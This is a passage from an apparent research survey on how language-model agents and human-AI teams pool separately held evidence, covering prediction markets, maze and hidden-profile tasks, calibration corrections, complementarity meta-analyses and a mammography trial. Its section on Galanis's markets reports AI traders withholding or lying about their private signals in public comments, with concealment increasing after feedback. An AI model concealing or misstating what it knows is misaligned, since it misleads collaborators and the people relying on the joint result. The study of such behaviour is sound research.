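| Hard | One fact | All three are true (and they are) | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are true (all three are) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

The medians come from a first wave of 1,772 markets in January 2026, with eight models including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The good result in the medium structure is weak evidence of pooling because the last agent to trade is given the false fact, so it can infer that the contract is worthless without using the price. Performance drops in the hard structure, where the last agent is given a true fact and has to infer from the earlier prices that the other two facts are also true.

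In the very hard structure, agents must learn from a price that doesn't move. The facts A, B and C are all true. Agent 1 sees B and C, agent 2 sees A and C, and agent 3 sees A and B.

1. Agent 1 can't tell whether A is true, so it sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been false, it would have set the price at 0. Everyone therefore learns that at least one of them is true.
2. Agent 2 can't tell whether B is true, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If C had been false, agent 2 would have known that B was true, and it would have moved the price to 1 or 0 depending on A. Everyone therefore learns that C is true.
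3. Agent 3 sees that A and B are true and now knows that C is too. Exactly two was the winning number, so it sets the price at 0.

This is a version of a well-known puzzle about people who can see each other's hats but not their own. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked them about it separately, but none recognized it in the market. An agent that learned nothing from the others' trades would price the contract at 0.5, and the median market finished at that price. Galanis compares this result with experiments in which most people reason no more than two steps about what others know.

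The medians don't show how badly some markets did. In the very hard structure, 30% of the first-wave markets closed within 0.1 of the wrong answer, and only 19% closed within 0.1 of the right one. If every market had reached the right price, the subsidy would have given each agent an average profit of £25. Instead, the agents lost an average of £46. The intermediate scores cancel when the agents' profits are added up, so the closing prices must have scored worse on average than the opening ones, which Galanis had set without any information. More capable models did better mainly by avoiding these very bad markets.

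Three other changes to the setup made no detectable difference to accuracy: letting the agents post public comments, running the market for six or nine rounds instead of three, and telling the agents to maximize their profit over the whole market instead of the current round. The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small average effects of comments and moderate effects of duration, but it could have missed a small effect of the profit instruction.

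Theory predicts all three null results for ideal traders, who would reach the right price anyway. The actual traders often didn't reach it. This makes the result for comments more surprising, because honest comments about the facts would have been enough to determine the contract's value in every structure.

The agents seem to have withheld some of what they knew. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40. A short comment can still disclose the key fact, so Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Concealment was more common in the three harder structures, where disclosure would have been most useful. It was less common in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds, even in rounds 3 and 6 of nine-round markets, when more trading was still to come. The first two agents did not become more open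 on their own last turns, when they had no later trades to protect. This pattern looks more like a habit associated with certain round numbers, or with the third agent's position, than a plan to protect profits.

Feedback didn't help either. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the first wave, and that public comments had made no difference. Accuracy didn't improve, and the agents concealed more.

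In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table compares them with the four most capable teams from January.

| Share of markets that closed within 0.1 of the right answer | January, four most capable teams | April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 22% | 17% |

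The stronger models improved on every structure except the very hard one, where two-thirds of their markets closed near 0.5 and about 10% closed near the wrong answer. Newer models have replaced all three, so current agents may do better on the very hard structure.

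## Do language-model agents pool what they separately see?

Developers increasingly divide work among language-model agents that see different information. Two coding agents may each have read half the files, or two companies' agents may each have access only to their own records. The AI traders in Galanis's markets had to infer each other's evidence mainly from a price. In experiments, even agents that can talk freely often don't tell each other what they know.

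### The collaboration gap

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 6 × 6 grid mazes. Two agents each received a text map that hid a random half of the cells, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move in free-form conversation. Their score was the share of the distance to the goal that they covered.

Each model attempted the mazes in three ways: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy of itself, with one half-map each. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. Only about a third did significantly worse alone with two half-maps, but almost all did significantly worse in pairs. So for most models, the difficulty came from working with a partner. Davidson and colleagues call the drop in performance in pairs the *collaboration gap*. It was especially large for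 small models trained to imitate larger ones.

Some of the failures were very basic. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). Neither noticed, because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order.

The opening message strongly affected the score. OpenAI's o3 began by defining a coordinate system and asking for the cells it couldn't see, while the weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. When the two worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of weaker models that continued without o3. That message couldn't have contained the solution, since o3 had seen only half the maze.

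Giving agents more turns to talk does not reliably help them pool information. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents a total of 128 tokens (word fragments) to spread over 2 to 16 turns. Results mostly stayed flat as turns increased, and on image-matching tasks they got worse, largely because the agents stopped early. The agents could have avoided any loss by splitting a two-turn exchange into smaller pieces. Extra turns did help agents find the one record that two databases shared, but with 16 turns, proposing records at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a roughly similar image-matching task, people succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used about 60 words per image between them.

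### When the shared facts favor the wrong answer

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the *hidden profile* task in 1985. In this task, the facts that everyone in a group has point to a wrong choice. The facts that reveal the right one are scattered among the members, who don't know which of their facts the others lack. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

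In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has well-supplied hotels, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
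- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice. The facts come in pairs, and each fact matters more to someone who knows the other. For example, a high river is much more alarming to someone who knows about the dam, so the agent that knows only about the river has little reason to emphasize it.

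Across 15 models, a single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% for groups that had the facts divided among their members and had to discuss them. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. People have the same difficulty, though less severely. On three of the tasks, people chose correctly 60.4% of the time with all the facts and 38.5% when they had to discuss divided facts, while GPT-4.1 fell from 73.3% to 23.3%.

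Li and colleagues then changed how agents shared their facts on 18 of the tasks:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Each gives one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then they decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message contains everything it knows | 92.6% | 98.2% |

These agents could combine the facts well once they had them. Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, with accuracy reaching only 46.7% on the three tasks where Li and colleagues tried it. The tasks are designed to mislead, so 30.1% is not an estimate of how often ordinary teams of agents fail.

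Even when agents share a fact, the group may give it too little weight. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports that a model making the group's decision gave more weight to facts labeled as known to more members, a bias that psychologists had already found in people.

### Agents that go along with the majority

An agent that has the right answer may also keep quiet about it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which only a few agents start with the right answer. An agent facing a contrary majority publicly goes along with it with probability w, and if it does, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, visible disagreement corrects other agents at a net rate g. In each round, the number of agents with the right answer is multiplied by about

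1 − wa + (1 − w)g,

so the minority grows only if w is below g/(g + a). With a = 0.5 and g = 0.6, for example, it wins the others over if its members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by comparing each agent's public answer with the one it gave when told that nobody would see it. They acknowledge that this private answer may not be what the model "really" believes. On three of four sets of tasks, discussion helped less the higher w was relative to its threshold. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful.

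Agents may defer less to a single partner than to a majority. In a chess game where each player saw a different board position, Eisenstein and colleagues found that models accepted a partner's correct proposals far more often than incorrect ones.

### Finding the facts in real documents

In practice, agents usually have to find the important facts before they can share them. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took questions from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each question, they identified a set of facts that were all needed and together enough to answer it. Across eight models, dividing these facts among several agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent. Success fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in the documents themselves.

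Messages from agents that lacked the key facts sometimes lowered a team's success rate. In one arrangement of a set of tax questions, some agents had documents that contained none of the key facts, and the team succeeded 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted those agents' messages and reran the final decision, success rose to 68.9%.

Park and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the quality of its team's final decisions. On financial questions held back for testing, its score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and more agents took part in the conversations. But the number of key facts mentioned in the conversations did not clearly increase, so better pooling may not explain the gain.

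### Sending probabilities instead of actions

Agents that can't share all their evidence can instead name the best action or give a probability for each action. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares these two options and uses a *chained-parity* task to show what the probabilities add.

Alice holds bits b₁ and b₃ and Bob holds b₂, and each bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. They must choose between action 1 and action 0. The probability that action 1 is right is

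p = 1/2 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

In the original parity example, neither party ever had a reason to move from 1/2. Here b₁ is informative by itself, and each later bit becomes useful to someone who knows the product of the bits before it. Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1:

| Round | Speaker | Probability sent | What it reveals | Action sent | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
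| 1 | Alice | 0.70 | b₁ = +1 | 1 | b₁ = +1 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.55 | b₂ = −1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 3 | Alice | 0.45 | b₃ = +1 | 1 | Nothing |

Alice opens with 0.70 because the other two terms depend on Bob's bit and average to zero. Bob infers b₁ from her number and subtracts 0.15. Alice then infers b₂ and subtracts 0.10. This gives the pooled forecast of 0.45, so action 0 is better. Each round of probabilities lowers the expected squared error by the square of that round's weight, which is 0.04 in the first round, 0.0225 in the second and 0.01 in the third.

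If they send only actions, Bob recommends action 1 whatever his bit is, because his probability is either 0.85 or 0.55. Alice learns nothing from this and stays at 0.70. More rounds don't help, and they end up choosing the worse action whenever b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, which is a quarter of the time. This lowers accuracy only slightly, because the better action is right only 55% of the time in those cases. Exchanging actions leads to the right action 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for exchanging probabilities.

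The probabilities work partly as a code here, because each combination of bits revealed so far gives a different probability. A listener who knows the weights can recover the bits exactly if the reports are precise, but language models may not give precise reports.

### Correcting distorted reports

Shi and colleagues model two common distortions. A speaker whose real probability is p, and who has just heard q, reports

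1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2).

The speaker is overconfident if c is above 1, and a positive λ pulls the report towards the last speaker's side.

With c = 1.4 and λ = 0, Bob changes 0.55 to 0.57 and 0.85 to 0.99. Alice can still work out his bit, but using his numbers without correcting them adds 0.01 to the expected squared error, as much as knowing the third bit would remove.

Deference can hide Bob's bit from Alice. With c = 0.8 and λ = 0.9, Bob hears 0.70 and reports 0.72 instead of 0.55. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85. Since 0.72 is closer to 0.85, she infers the wrong bit and ends at 0.95 instead of 0.45.

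A record of past conversations can undo this. If action 1 was right 55% of the time when Alice said 0.70 and Bob then said 0.72, a program can replace Bob's 0.72 with 0.55 before Alice receives it. Shi and colleagues fit a small model, much as stacking does, to predict the right action from the speaker's raw report and the previous corrected report. They then send the model's prediction in place of the raw report. The model needs the previous report because the amount of deference to remove depends on it. With enough data, the corrected reports satisfy conversation calibration, and in the chained-parity task they equal the true probabilities for any c above zero. At c = 0, Bob's report depends only on what he heard, so no correction can recover his evidence.

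The method worked well on small neural networks that Shi and colleagues trained to solve Davidson's mazes. The networks' success rate rose over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. Adding artificial overconfidence and deference made the success rate fall sharply, and the correction restored nearly all of the loss.

### Tests on four GPT models

Shi and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, all since superseded, on mazes with a single route. The agents exchanged messages for four rounds before each move, and one wrong move meant they failed the maze. The researchers fitted the corrections on 100 mazes and tested them on 30 others, with ten runs of each.

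Asking the models to state probabilities rather than name a move helped GPT-4.1 mini slightly, while the other three did about the same or worse. Correcting the stated probabilities at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds.

A small improvement in accuracy per move can double the share of mazes finished, because the route from corner to corner takes at least ten moves. Agents that independently got each move right 80% of the time would finish about 11% of ten-move mazes, and at 86% they would finish about 22%.

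Part of the gain also had little to do with pooling evidence. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, which a correction can learn without information about the particular maze. Shi and colleagues tested a naive rule that replaced any forecast favoring up or left with even odds on down and right. For GPT-5.4 nano, this rule did about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better after several rounds, which is the better evidence that agents used the corrected probabilities. This small difference is uncertain because there were only 30 test mazes, and repeating each one ten times doesn't make the sample more varied.

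Even with the correction, the GPT models did far worse than the small networks trained on the mazes. The correction can't restore evidence missing from a report, and the receiving model may not reason well about the probabilities it gets. The prompts also included an instruction to hurry because moves were timed, which may have lowered all the results.

An alternative is to ask a model the same question ten times and send the share of answers for each move. This requires ten times as many responses. It worked about as well as the correction for GPT-4.1 mini, but no better than stated probabilities for GPT-5.4 nano.

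Most surprisingly, success was close to zero for both models tested when each agent received the previous agent's full written response. With the whole map, GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes. This is weak evidence against free conversation in general, because each agent received only its partner's latest response. Davidson and colleagues' agents could reread the whole dialogue, and several of their pairs did well.

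### When the facts themselves are needed

Correcting agents' probabilities can't help when those probabilities are accurate but leave out the evidence that matters. Chu and Shen tested this with a version of their connector problem, which involves checking whether a delivered connector matches the order. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave the right answer in all 60. Two of the three models had stated exactly the right probabilities, so theirs needed no correction.

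Sending facts is harder when the sender doesn't know which ones matter. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a table of service decisions and the other had the error code to look up. With 64 tokens for messages, the agents got the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the first sent as much of the table as would fit. When the second agent first said which code it needed, two Qwen models were right every time. A third model, Gemma, left the code out of its request in 32 of 50 cases and did no better by asking first.

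## What happens when one predictor is far more capable than the other?

The agents in those experiments were mostly copies of one model, or models of similar ability. A strong AI system, by contrast, is often much more accurate alone than the person working with it. How much the person can still add depends on what they know that the AI doesn't, and their accuracy is a poor measure of that.

Suppose Y is how much longer or shorter than average a patient will stay in hospital, scaled to have a variance of 1. Y is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts. The first has variance 0.8 and depends on the patient's records, which an AI has read. The second has variance 0.1 and depends on things only a nurse has noticed. The third is noise, with variance 0.1.

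The AI and the nurse each forecast the part they can see. The AI misses the nurse's part and the noise, so its mean squared error is 0.2. The nurse's error is 0.9, barely better than the error of 1 from always forecasting an average stay. But adding the two forecasts leaves only the noise, an error of 0.1, so the nurse's evidence halves the AI's error.

If we replace the nurse with a junior doctor who has read most of the AI's records and can predict 0.7 of the 0.8, the doctor's error is 0.3, a third of the nurse's. But she adds nothing to the AI's prediction, because the AI has already seen all her evidence.

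A plain average of the AI's and the nurse's forecasts halves each one, giving an error of 0.8/4 + 0.1/4 + 0.1 = 0.325, which is worse than the AI alone. Even the best weights that add up to 1, with eight-ninths on the AI, reduce the error only to 0.189. The two forecasts predict different parts of the stay, so the right weight for each is 1. Least squares would produce these weights with a long enough record.

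The same record can show whether someone knows anything the AI doesn't, even if they can't explain it. Alur and colleagues (2024) developed a method that finds groups of cases one predictor can't tell apart, where the other's predictions may still help. If the nurse's forecasts track the outcomes within a group of patients who look identical to the AI, she must have evidence the AI lacks. In the example, her forecasts have a covariance of 0.1 with the AI's errors, while the junior doctor's have none.

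### Three ways to divide the work

A team can let the person decide after seeing the AI's forecast, use a rule to combine both forecasts, or use a router to assign each case to one party. Computer scientists call the last approach *learning to defer*. In the example, assuming that both parties report honestly, the results are:

| Arrangement | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 0.900 |
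| Plain average | 0.325 |
| Nurse decides, but counts the AI's forecast at half strength | 0.300 |
| AI alone | 0.200 |
| Best weighted average | 0.189 |
| Best router that sees only the AI's evidence | 0.181 |
| Best router that sees both parties' evidence | 0.171 |
| Sum of both forecasts (the pooled forecast) | 0.100 |

The router in the sixth row picks the nurse in 28% of cases, when the AI's forecast is close to zero and she therefore misses little by not having read the records. Even a router with all the evidence reaches only 0.171, because it must still choose one party's forecast in each case.

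### What a combining rule loses

Adding forecasts works only if the person can state one, and people often give just an answer, such as a diagnosis. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows what is lost in this case, using a model in which the combining rule receives all of the AI's probabilities but only a single answer from the person.

Suppose a doctor's evidence puts the chance of a disease at 60% in one group of patients and 90% in another of the same size. In the model, she says "ill" at those same rates. If the AI can't tell the groups apart, the best forecast after she says "ill" is 78% for everyone, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. The rule can't distinguish a hesitant "ill" from a confident one. Asking her for a probability would recover this difference, as would collecting many independent answers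 to the same case.

A more elaborate rule updates the AI's probabilities using a table of how often the person gives each answer when each outcome is true. If the person and the AI have looked at the same image, this counts their shared evidence twice.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested this rule on 28,997 image classifications by 145 people. The AI version with the best-calibrated confidence never produced the best combined predictions, presumably because an underconfident AI partly offsets the double counting. They then simulated a person who knew only a patient's age, sex and skin lesion location, while the AI saw only the image. With this separate evidence, the best-calibrated AI did produce the best combined predictions.

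### What a router can't see

A router has to identify which predictor is more likely to be right, though it doesn't need to merge their evidence. Suppose an AI is right for 80% of the patients in some group. For a quarter of these patients, a doctor notices a telling sign and is right 95% of the time. For the rest, she is right 60% of the time, so her overall accuracy is 69%. A router that has only the AI's inputs compares 80% with 69% and sends every patient to the AI. Sending the doctor only the patients with the telling sign would raise the team's accuracy to 84%, but the router can't identify them.

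Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss disappears only if the hidden evidence never changes which predictor is more likely to be right. They also point out that the more detailed the doctor's expertise is, the more closely the router has to track it, until the router has almost enough information to replace her. The doctor could instead step in whenever she notices a telling sign, but then she has to examine every patient.

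### When the person has the last word

In most human–AI teams, the person sees the AI's forecast and then decides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of such advice as the value of the AI's extra evidence minus a penalty for using it badly. With squared error, the penalty is the usual mean squared distance from the pooled forecast.

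The nurse can therefore gain a great deal from the AI and still do worse than the AI alone. If she adds her own evidence correctly but shrinks the AI's forecast by a fraction t, her error is 0.1 + 0.8t². She does better than the AI only if t is below about 35%. A person with less to add must use the AI's forecast more accurately to do better than the AI. If the part the nurse knew had variance 0.01 instead of 0.1, the limit on t would be about 11%.

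People may also count shared evidence twice. In Amin and colleagues' model, the person and the AI each see some of many small clues, and the person treats the AI's forecast as independent evidence. The effect depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Measure precision as one over the variance of the noise in a party's evidence, and suppose the person's precision equals that of the prior:

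- At 25% overlap, AI advice always helps the person, and the two together beat the AI alone until its precision is about 2.6 times the person's.
- At 60% overlap, advice from an AI with less than 0.4 times the person's precision makes the person worse. The two together are best between 0.4 and 1.2 times, and the AI alone is best above that.
- Above 75% overlap, the two together never beat the better party.

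A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which better-calibrated AI confidence did not help people use advice well. They credit Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez with the explanation that ordinary calibration doesn't account for what the person knows. For example, suppose an AI gives many patients a 70% chance of illness. The doctor was already worried about half of them, and 90% of that half are ill, compared with 50% of the rest. The AI is calibrated overall, but its 70% is wrong for both groups. The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, so that it gives the first group 90% and the second 50%. This is close to conversation calibration with a single exchange.

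It also helps if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each 0.1 increase on that scale, the team's lead in accuracy over its better member was about 2 percentage points larger.

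### An experiment on fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested several ways of dividing the work. They recruited Americans online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The researchers converted the AI's answers into calibrated probabilities.

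They first had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each with the AI's probability in view. When that probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants would have done better to follow the AI. When it was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only guess. A second round with new participants tested policies based on this pattern:

| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
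| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |
| Best use of both parties' probabilities, calculated afterwards | 75.3% |

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so the human evidence added something. Most of that gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they handled added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

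The router nearly matched the best combination here, unlike in the hospital example. One reason is that classification accuracy depends only on which side of one half each forecast falls, so weak human evidence rarely matters when the AI is confident. Under squared error, the same evidence would improve the forecast in every case.

Participants gave the AI too little influence mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. When they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's rating was near certain, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated 0.5.

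An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and other colleagues (2023) found the opposite bias. In log odds, someone combining independent evidence correctly would give the AI's forecast and their own a weight of 1 each. The radiologists gave the AI's forecast a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.87, while the fact-checkers gave the AI's 0.8 and their own 1.6. Suppose the prior is 1/2, the AI's forecast is 0.9 and a person's own evidence alone implies 0.3. The correct answer is 0.79, but the radiologists' weights give 0.46 and the fact-checkers' give 0.60. Training people to trust AI more might therefore help the radiologists but do little for the fact-checkers.

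### Combining lists of possible answers

Other methods use lists of possible answers, which may suit a doctor better than probabilities. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person lists the answers they consider plausible, and the AI removes some and adds others. The best final list includes an answer from the person's list if the AI's probability for it is above one threshold, and a new answer if the AI's probability for it is above a second threshold.

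Suppose a doctor lists flu and pneumonia, and the AI gives flu 5%, pneumonia 55% and a blood clot in the lung 30%. If the threshold is 8% for keeping a listed answer and 25% for adding a new one, the final list is pneumonia and a blood clot.

We set both thresholds from past cases. To keep 95% of the right answers that doctors list, we choose a threshold that the AI's probability for the right answer met in at least 95% of past cases where the doctor had listed it. To recover 70% of the right answers that doctors miss, we choose the threshold for additions in the same way, using cases where the doctor had missed the right answer. If a doctor's lists contain the right answer 80% of the time, the final lists will contain it at least 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however good or bad the AI is, provided that new cases resemble the old ones, but a poor AI will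 need long lists to meet it.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* extends this to conversations. It adjusts the thresholds after every case because people change their behavior as they get used to the AI. In one test, 50 people saw a cluttered picture for a second, gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes it contained, and revised their range after seeing the AI's list. The algorithm kept the AI's errors near their targets throughout.

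But it controls only the AI's lists, and people don't always follow them. With one version of the algorithm, participants who had missed the right number ended up with it 35.8% of the time when the AI's list included it and 6.4% when it didn't. With another version, participants who had the right number abandoned it 35.3% of the time when the AI's list left it out and 5.1% when the list included it. The lists may not explain all of these differences, because the AI probably made more errors on pictures that were also harder for people.

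### How often does the team beat its better member?

Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find that this is not the usual result. Their earlier meta-analysis, from 2024, covered 370 comparisons, mostly with older kinds of AI. The new one covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Both measure differences in standard deviations of performance:

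| Human–AI team compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row for 2026 rests on 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and humans checked little of their work.

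*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the 2024 result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger, and treats this as the central finding. Teams outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A plausible reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to take advice about it.

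Physicians with access to a more capable model can still score far below the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The cases were written vignettes, so the physicians had no extra evidence from seeing a patient. They had little information to add and could lose a lot of accuracy by overruling the model.

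*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports an exception. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. The people in this study worked jointly with the model, and a conversation can draw out knowledge that a single piece of advice would not.

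### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test described here is a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

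*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes an AI that scored mammograms for risk. One radiologist read those scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI acted partly as a router, but its score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, not whether a radiologist or the AI did. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

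| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Sánchez. The trial met its aim of showing that cancers found between screenings did not become much more common. These cancers fell by 12%, though the drop could be due to chance.

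These results make a good case for AI-supported screening over screening by two radiologists. They don't establish complementarity, because no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. We can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgment, or by how much. The trial also introduced the routing and the detection support together, so we can't separate their effects.

### Does complementarity shrink as AI improves?

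In the hospital example, how much the nurse contributes depends on how the AI improves. If it learns to predict most of what had looked like noise, its error falls from 0.2 towards 0.1, and the nurse's evidence still removes 0.1, which is now a larger share of the remaining error. If the AI instead gets the information she notices, perhaps through a camera or by talking to the patient, her contribution disappears.

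A predictor can also improve mostly at using evidence that people already have. The study of mammogram-reading software compared two versions of one system. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening, but these figures suggest the upgrade did little to catch cancers that radiologists had missed.

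Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep counting shared evidence twice, the AI must eventually do better alone than as an adviser. This depends on the AI having enough to learn from. In their model, the AI draws its clues from a limited pool that excludes, for example, some bedside observations. At 25% overlap, it needs about 2.6 times the person's precision to do better alone, and it may run out of clues before reaching that level.

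Fact-checking gives the person much less of an advantage. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web search replaced GPT-4o. The new model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and its advantage over the AI alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people made every decision after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

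This forecast assumes that people would respond to a probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Bad labels may also account for part of the remaining gain. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, 12 were statements whose official answer was wrong or ambiguous. The participants were also amateurs with a search engine, so they could find little that a model with web search could not.

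The meta-analyses show no clear trend. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is within the later estimate's margin of error, and the two sets of experiments differ in both their tasks and their AI systems. The newer experiments also had to pass peer review before Vaccaro and colleagues could include them, so we can probably learn little from them about the strongest current models.

People's own abilities may change too. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. A single before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. Because the AI can also find these growths, a decline in the doctors' skill might not reduce what they add while the AI is working well, but it would leave them less able to notice when the AI isn't.

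## Which methods withstand deliberate misreporting?

The nurse and the AI in the hospital example both reported honestly, but a party that gains from a particular forecast may not. The combiner's defenses depend mainly on what it can check. If it will learn the outcome, it can pay forecasters for accuracy, which is a fairly strong defense. Checking forecasters' past reports against earlier outcomes is a weaker one. Sometimes the combiner can check a report only against other people's reports.

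### Forecasters with a stake in the forecast

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who cares only about the score. Suppose that Alice sells flood barriers and believes a flood has probability p. She loses her squared error, but she also gains k for each unit of probability she reports. If she reports r, her expected payoff is

kr − (r − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is highest at r = p + k/2. With k = 0.2, she reports 0.6 when she believes 0.5.

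If Bob knows k, he can subtract k/2 from her report. This doesn't change her incentives, because each extra point she reports still raises his forecast by one point. The correction fails only near the top of the scale, where she reports 1 for every belief above 0.9. If Bob doesn't know k, he can't tell an inflated 0.6 from an honest one.

Larger payments shrink the distortion. If the score counts ten times as much, Alice reports only p + k/20. But Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no payment rule with a finite budget removes it entirely. In their example, a city spends ℓ times the average forecast of n experts on flood barriers. Let β be its budget for paying the experts, and let γ be the sum of their stakes, where a stake is what an expert gains or loses per dollar spent on barriers. Ignoring constants, the worst-case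 error in spending is at least

γℓ²/(βn),

and a quadratic score achieves this. More experts help only if their total stakes stay the same. If every expert owns shares in the same construction company, γ grows in step with n and the advantage disappears.

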